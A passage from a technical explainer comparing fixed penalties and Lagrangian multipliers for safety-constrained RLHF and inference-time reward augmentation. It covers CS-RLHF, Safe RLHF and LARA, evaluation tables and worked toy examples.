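where J_R is the expected reward and J_C is the average cost minus its threshold. The penalty acts only when the average cost is above the threshold. Rectified policy optimization, by contrast, applies the maximum to each response, so under CS-RLHF very safe answers can still offset dangerous ones.

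By the theorem, if all rewards are between −R and R, a penalty of at least R/ε keeps the average cost of the best policy at most ε above the threshold. That policy's expected reward is also at least as high as the best possible within the original constraint. The proof assumes that the best policy within the constraint has an expected reward of at least zero. Without this assumption, the proof requires a penalty of at least 2R/ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two penalties are 100 and 200.

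The theorem describes an ideal optimum, not the policy that PPO produces. An ordinary Lagrangian with the right λ also has an ideal optimum that meets the constraint, and Latham and Moharrami's result covers the last iterate. The objection about averages therefore applies to alternating updates of policy and multiplier, not to multipliers in general.

#### The evidence for CS-RLHF

People compared the models' answers to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 54% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Against stepwise alignment, it won 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness.

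CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. Human reviewers judged one response per prompt.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

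The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, but much more with the new one, probably because it almost never switched off with Safe RLHF's older model. In another test, the older model misclassified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, while the new one misclassified only 22. If nearly every response counts as harmful, the average cost stays above the threshold and the penalty acts like an ordinary fixed weight.

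That error rate is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported for their cost models, so the tests may have used different versions of the model or different data. The prompts in the table also came from the CS-RLHF team's evaluation set and probably resemble the new cost model's training data, which would favor that model.

### Is "large enough" easier to choose?

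In theory, a penalty that switches off at the floor works at any value above the correct multiplier. In the two-response example, the correct multiplier is 1.203. A fixed weight of 1.5 on s would make the policy choose B 73% of the time, well above the 60% that the floor requires. With the penalty, the best policy chooses B exactly 60% of the time, whether the penalty is 1.5, 15 or 150.

A developer can even calculate a safe value. Latham and Moharrami prove that the correct multiplier is at most

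(best objective without the constraint − objective of a policy that exceeds the floor) / (amount by which that policy exceeds it).

In the example, a policy that always chooses B exceeds the floor by 0.4. The formula then gives 2.66, so any penalty above that is large enough.

A large penalty can cause problems in training because the gradient changes abruptly when the constraint switches on or off. In the toy model from the section on oscillation, with β and η both at 0.1, a penalty of 30 would move θ from just above its limit of 1 to about −1.9 in one step, and θ would then need about 28 steps to return. PPO's clipping limits such jumps, but a very large penalty can still keep a policy well within its limit.

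Pandit and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With λ = 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had low rewards. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) remained unsafe. Once λ is large enough, raising it further would not reduce the reward at the ideal optimum, so the lost reward at λ = 30 probably comes from the training process.

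The researchers chose the penalty for their main method by trying several values, and they acknowledge that the right choice depends on the task. So a fixed penalty also needs tuning, although a wider range of values may work than for an ordinary fixed weight. If the developer sets the penalty too low, the policy can keep violating the constraint until training ends, whereas an online multiplier would continue to rise.

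### Applying the trade-off during generation

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) leaves the language model unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues sample responses to a small set of calibration prompts, find λ by bisection, and use r − λc to choose among responses at inference. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling with this combined score.

Changing the safety threshold requires only a new search for λ, with no retraining. But each request takes more compute, because the model has to generate several responses and two other models have to score them.

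Chittepu and colleagues consider the method exact for best-of-n sampling and a heuristic when the scores guide individual tokens. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the calculation assumes a policy tilted with a particular β. Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring response, and its strength depends on n, so it matches the tilted policy closely only if n suits β.

They matched well enough in the experiments. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values violated the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Best-of-n with this λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless on 1,024 test prompts, as scored by separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods.

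GPT-4o-mini gave similar ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers argue that it doesn't properly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. They may be right, but the ratings would also be similar if changing λ mainly altered features that affect the scoring models' scores and not other readers' judgments.

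### When the calculated λ is wrong

A λ calculated in advance is right only if the trained policy behaves as the formula predicts. If training in the two-response example achieves only half of the intended change in the log odds, a policy trained with λ = 1.203 chooses B 55% of the time instead of 60%. An online multiplier would keep rising in response to the shortfall until it reached 1.405, where the policy meets the floor.

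Differences between the calibration prompts and those in real use can cause the same problem. If the calibration set contains a smaller share of dangerous requests, the calculated λ will usually be too low. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher values of λ. This accounts for chance variation within the set, but not for kinds of requests missing from it.

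Score models are also less reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on. The reference model's samples may contain few of the responses that a trained policy learns to produce, so a calculation based on those samples can miss scoring errors that matter later. An online multiplier is updated using the new responses, but the updates rely on the same cost model. If that model gives a harmful answer a low cost, neither method will raise λ.

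A developer could combine the two approaches by calculating λ from the reference model's samples, starting training from that value, and letting a slow online multiplier correct it. The multiplier would then start close to its final value, which should reduce the large early swings seen in the toy model. The developer would still need fresh human judgments of the policy's responses to find errors in the cost model.
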